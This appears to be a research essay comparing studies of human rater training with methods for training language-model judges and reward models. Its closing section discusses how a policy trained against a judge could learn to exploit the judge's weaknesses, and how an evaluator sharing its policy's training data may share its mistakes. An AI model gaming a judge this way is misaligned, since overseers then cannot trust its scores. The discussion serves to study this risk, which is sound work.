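Rater A rates everyone too high. Rater B underrates Ann and overrates Ben. Rater C gets each person's average rating right, but rates everyone too high on rapport and too low on handling conflict. Rater D also gets the averages right, but misjudges each person's strengths.

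If Ann and Ben are instead two answers to the same prompt, and the dimensions are criteria such as accuracy and clarity, a reward benchmark that asks which answer is better overall tests only differential elevation, and only roughly. Raters A, C and D get full marks. Rater B fails, but would have passed if B's errors had been half a point instead of one, because Ann would have stayed ahead.

Rater A's leniency would make no difference in GRPO either, because a constant added to every reward cancels out. It matters when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold. If an answer needs an average of 4 to be published, the experts reject Ben at 3 and Rater A accepts him at 4. Leniency can also create ties near the top of the scale, since Rater A would have to give 7 both to an answer that deserves 7 and to one that deserves 6. Rater D's errors matter when the reward depends on a single criterion.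 D gives Ann and Ben the same score on conflict, so a policy rewarded on conflict alone would learn nothing from comparing them.

Training can improve one of these components while worsening another. *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* followed eleven primary school teachers who marked pupils' spoken English before and after training. Their rankings of the pupils became more consistent, but the differences between strict and lenient teachers grew. With so few teachers, this result may be particular to the group, but a test based only on rankings would have shown the improvement and not the wider differences in strictness.

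Stamoulis measured all four components in 129 students who had received frame-of-reference training, error training, or an unrelated lesson with the same practice videos. Elevation error was smallest after error training, at 0.41, compared with 0.57 after frame-of-reference training and 0.63 in the control group. Frame-of-reference training increased elevation error from 0.39 but improved the other three components. In contrast, Pulakos had found that accuracy training removed leniency and error training did not. A gain on one component is therefore weak evidence of gains on the others, even when the training has the same name.

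### What trained raters carry over to new cases

The usual explanation for frame-of-reference training is that it changes raters' schemas, which are the ways they organise what they know about performance. In *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, Gorman and Rentsch (2009) had 144 students rate the similarity of every pair of 15 things a manager might do. A statistical method turned each student's ratings into a map that placed similar behaviours close together, which was then compared with a map based on experts' ratings. Trained students' maps were closer to the experts' than those of the control group, and students with closer maps rated performance more accurately. The second finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a better schema causes better ratings. Students who paid more attention might have done better on both.

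A schema might also help raters remember what they saw. Woehr (1994), in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, predicted that frame-of-reference training would improve recall as well as accuracy. According to *Frame of reference rater training issues*, trained raters recall more behaviours, but the quality of their recall does not necessarily improve unless the course also teaches them how to observe. The same study found that the gain in accuracy could last through a two-week gap between training and rating. This is encouraging, although many supervisors rate their staff only once or twice a year.

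There is also evidence that training can be specific to one kind of judgement. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, gave each of 144 students one of two forms. On one, students rated how well each manager performed, from 1 to 7. On the other, they recorded how many times each manager had shown specific behaviours, from 0 to 3 or more. A third of the students learned standards of good and bad performance, a third learned to notice and count behaviours, and the rest did a role-play exercise.

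| Training | Average error when rating performance (1 to 7) | Average error when counting behaviours (0 to 3+) |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 1.36 | 0.41 |
| Standards of performance | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Counting behaviours | 1.17 | 0.20 |

Learning to count halved counting errors and made performance ratings somewhat more accurate, whereas learning the standards greatly improved performance ratings but did not improve counting. Unfamiliarity with the form can't explain this, because all the trained students practised on the form they would later use and received feedback. Pulakos suggests that once raters have classed a manager as "effective", they remember what effective managers do and lose track of what this one did.

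A dissertation by Robert Heneman is consistent with this explanation. Its raters judged traits more accurately than behaviours, and Heneman tentatively concludes that people organise what they see of someone's performance around traits. However, Roch and colleagues found that reports of behaviour are among the most improved measures, which does not fit easily with the right-hand column. Pulakos's experiment is still useful because it shows that people can practise a form, receive feedback on it, and gain nothing if the lesson concerns a different skill.

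### Weak and strong performers

In *Beyond rating accuracy*, Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024) pooled four experiments with 471 students at three American universities. The students rated two recordings from a real assessment centre, where observers score candidates on job-like exercises. One showed a weak manager and the other a strong one. Among the 302 students with frame-of-reference training, the difference between the two managers accounted for 55% of the variation in the ratings. In the control group it accounted for 34%, and more of the variation came from random error and disagreements between students. The university where the training took place made almost no difference.

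The researchers conclude that training helps mainly in rating weak performers, since the trained and untrained groups rated the strong manager almost identically. They also suggest that untrained raters may inflate the scores of weak staff, but the expert scores published with the study do not support this. Averaged over the five dimensions, the experts and the untrained students both gave the weak manager 2.86 out of 5, while the trained students gave 2.76. There was therefore no overall inflation for training to correct, though training did make individual ratings more consistent and bring the profile of strengths and weaknesses a little closer to the experts'.

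The conclusion about weak performers also depends on one weak manager and one strong one. Gorman's earlier dissertation used these two recordings and two more. Experts gave the additional strong manager an average score of 3.82, while trained students averaged 3.76 and untrained students 3.35, so training evidently can help with strong performers. Some of the benefit in all of these experiments may come from practice alone, as McCusker and Hauenstein's results suggest, because the control groups never rated a practice video.

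### Whose standard is it?

In nearly all of this research, "accuracy" means agreement with scores that the researchers chose, and frame-of-reference training teaches people how to arrive at those scores. A sceptic could say that the training teaches conformity. If the scores reflected a mistaken belief that good managers talk fast, trained raters would learn to reward fast talking and their measured accuracy would rise.

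The quality of the standard varies widely. Borman's *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977) had 14 experts rate the videos that Pulakos later used, and their median agreement was 0.97. Gorman's scores came from three graduate students with experience as assessors, who watched the recordings separately and then settled their differences. Stamoulis used the average ratings of 193 undergraduates, so an "accurate" rater in that study was one who agreed with the typical student.

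Researchers reply that trainees are tested on managers they did not see in training, so they must have learned something more general than a list of scores. Borman's actors also followed scripts written to show particular levels of performance, and the experts' ratings had a median correlation of 0.93 with the intended levels. The experts were therefore detecting something that was really in the videos. This doesn't fully answer the sceptic, since scriptwriters and experts may share mistaken ideas about management.

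Ratings that predict an outside measure of performance would be better evidence, because the trainers don't control that measure. Gorman describes one such study, by Schleicher and others (2002), with 122 assessors and 58 candidates at an assessment centre. Frame-of-reference training improved both the ratings' accuracy and their relationship to an outside criterion. With 58 candidates, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so the size of that improvement is uncertain. Other results from outside the laboratory are less impressive. Stamoulis reviews a two-day course for university supervisors that produced only a limited gain in accuracy, and the physician Anthony Dambro notes that studies of rater training in medical education have had mixed results.

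Employers sometimes want conformity. Two supervisors who apply the same company policy should reach the same rating, whether or not the policy is wise. A developer who wants a model to apply a written style guide also wants conformity. But agreement is not enough for a developer who needs to know whether a proof, a diagnosis or a plan is sound, and a benchmark can measure only agreement if its labels come from the same source as the judge's training data.

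### Comparing rater training with judge training

Most parts of frame-of-reference training have a rough counterpart in the methods that train language models to judge:

| Training people | Training model judges | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scores | Marks from a program, or recorded preferences | A program's marks are exact but exist only for checkable tasks |
| Practice cases | The policy's own rollouts, or pairs of answers | Rollouts show only the range of quality that one policy produces |
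| Dimensions with behavioural examples | Rubrics, or criteria in the judging prompt | Many judging exercises ask only whether an answer is correct |
| Discussion of the experts' reasons | Rewards for giving the right reasons | Most methods reward only the verdict |

SPARK's exercises give the model a great deal of practice with immediate feedback, but almost no explanation. If people are any guide, that may be enough to improve accuracy on similar cases, since practice and feedback produced most of the improvement in McCusker and Hauenstein's experiment. Discussing the reasons for a score may matter more for a model than for a person. A model rewarded only for its verdicts can reach the right ones for the wrong reasons, whereas people start training with a reasonable idea of why a manager might deserve a low score.

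Research on rater training also suggests choosing practice cases deliberately. Bernardin and Buckley wanted raters to practise on outstanding, average and unsatisfactory examples. A policy that is good at maths will produce few unsatisfactory answers to easy problems, and one that is bad at maths will produce few outstanding answers to hard ones. Chen and colleagues partly address this by putting equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every batch, but those two categories give a judge no practice at telling an adequate essay from an excellent one.

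Vague standards seem to be harder to teach. Pulakos's accuracy training improved ratings on only three of the five dimensions. It worked for "developing the subordinate", whose top rating describes concrete acts such as setting up a training programme and fixing dates to review progress, but not for "establishing and maintaining rapport", whose top rating mentions a warm and supportive manner. Pulakos offers this difference in clarity only as a possible explanation. If it is right and also holds for models, judge training will work least well on subjective tasks, where developers most need judges.

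In the two-form experiment, practice at noticing specific behaviour helped students with overall ratings, but learning the standards for overall ratings did not help them notice specific behaviour. A similar test for models would train one judge to find the faulty step in a solution and another to give an overall verdict, then test each on both tasks. SPARK's version trained on full reasoning did better on RewardBench 2 than the version trained on final answers alone. This is consistent with the student results, though neither version had to locate an error.

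### Does doing a job make someone a better judge of it?

A policy trained only to answer resembles a person who has done a job but never rated anyone. Research on human raters leaves open whether doing a job makes someone better at rating others, though some indirect evidence suggests it does. Gorman cites a study in which higher-ranking navy personnel organised their knowledge of teamwork more as experts do than lower-ranking personnel did, and raters who organise their knowledge in a more expert-like way tend to be more accurate. But these findings come from different people doing different tasks, and rank reflects experience at supervising others as well as at doing the work.

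*The Effect of Ability and Motivation on the Accuracy of Performance Evaluation* found that neither factor significantly affected how accurately people rated recruiting interviewers. Ability there seems to mean skill at rating, not skill at interviewing, so the result doesn't settle whether good interviewers rate other interviewers more accurately. But people can improve at rating without experience of the job. Pulakos's undergraduates reduced their average error by 31% after 90 minutes of accuracy training, and probably few of them had managed a problem employee. Studies that directly compare answering practice with judging practice in language models are therefore better evidence about models than any of the research on supervisors.

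### Where the analogy fails

All the managers in these experiments were on tape, and most were actors following a script. They were not trying to find out what the raters would reward, and none of the 30 ratings each of Pulakos's students gave changed what the next manager did. In reinforcement learning, every score changes the policy slightly, and there are far more scores. A single pass through URPO's 180,000 open-ended prompts, with eight answers each, would require 1.44 million.

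Employees try to impress their supervisors, but they get few attempts and little precise feedback. So even a large gain from rater training is evidence only about judging performances that were fixed in advance, like the answers in a reward benchmark. It isn't evidence of how accurately trained raters would judge people who had thousands of chances to find the raters' weaknesses.

Frame-of-reference training might even make raters easier to exploit, because it ties high scores to particular behaviours. A candidate who learns that stating the purpose of a meeting earns credit for leadership can state it in every meeting, whether or not it helps. A more relevant experiment would let candidates practise repeatedly in front of trained or untrained raters and tell them their scores each time. Independent experts would then judge whether the candidates had become better managers.

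A human supervisor may also notice a mistake because they think differently from the employee, whereas a side-effect evaluator that scores its own policy may have learned the same mistake from the same data. The closest human equivalent is a group of raters who have had the same training. In Gorman's dissertation, the experts gave one of the weak managers an average of 2.86, while the trained students averaged 2.38 and the untrained students 2.90. Individual trained students were still more accurate, with a typical error of about 0.90 points compared with 1.06, because their ratings were less scattered. But their errors tended to be in the same direction, so averaging the ratings of many trained students would give a worse estimate than averaging those of many untrained students.

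Trained and untrained judges' averages for the same recording were much closer in the pooled data, so the size of that shared error is doubtful. Even if the error was small, agreement among judges with the same training is weak evidence that they are right.
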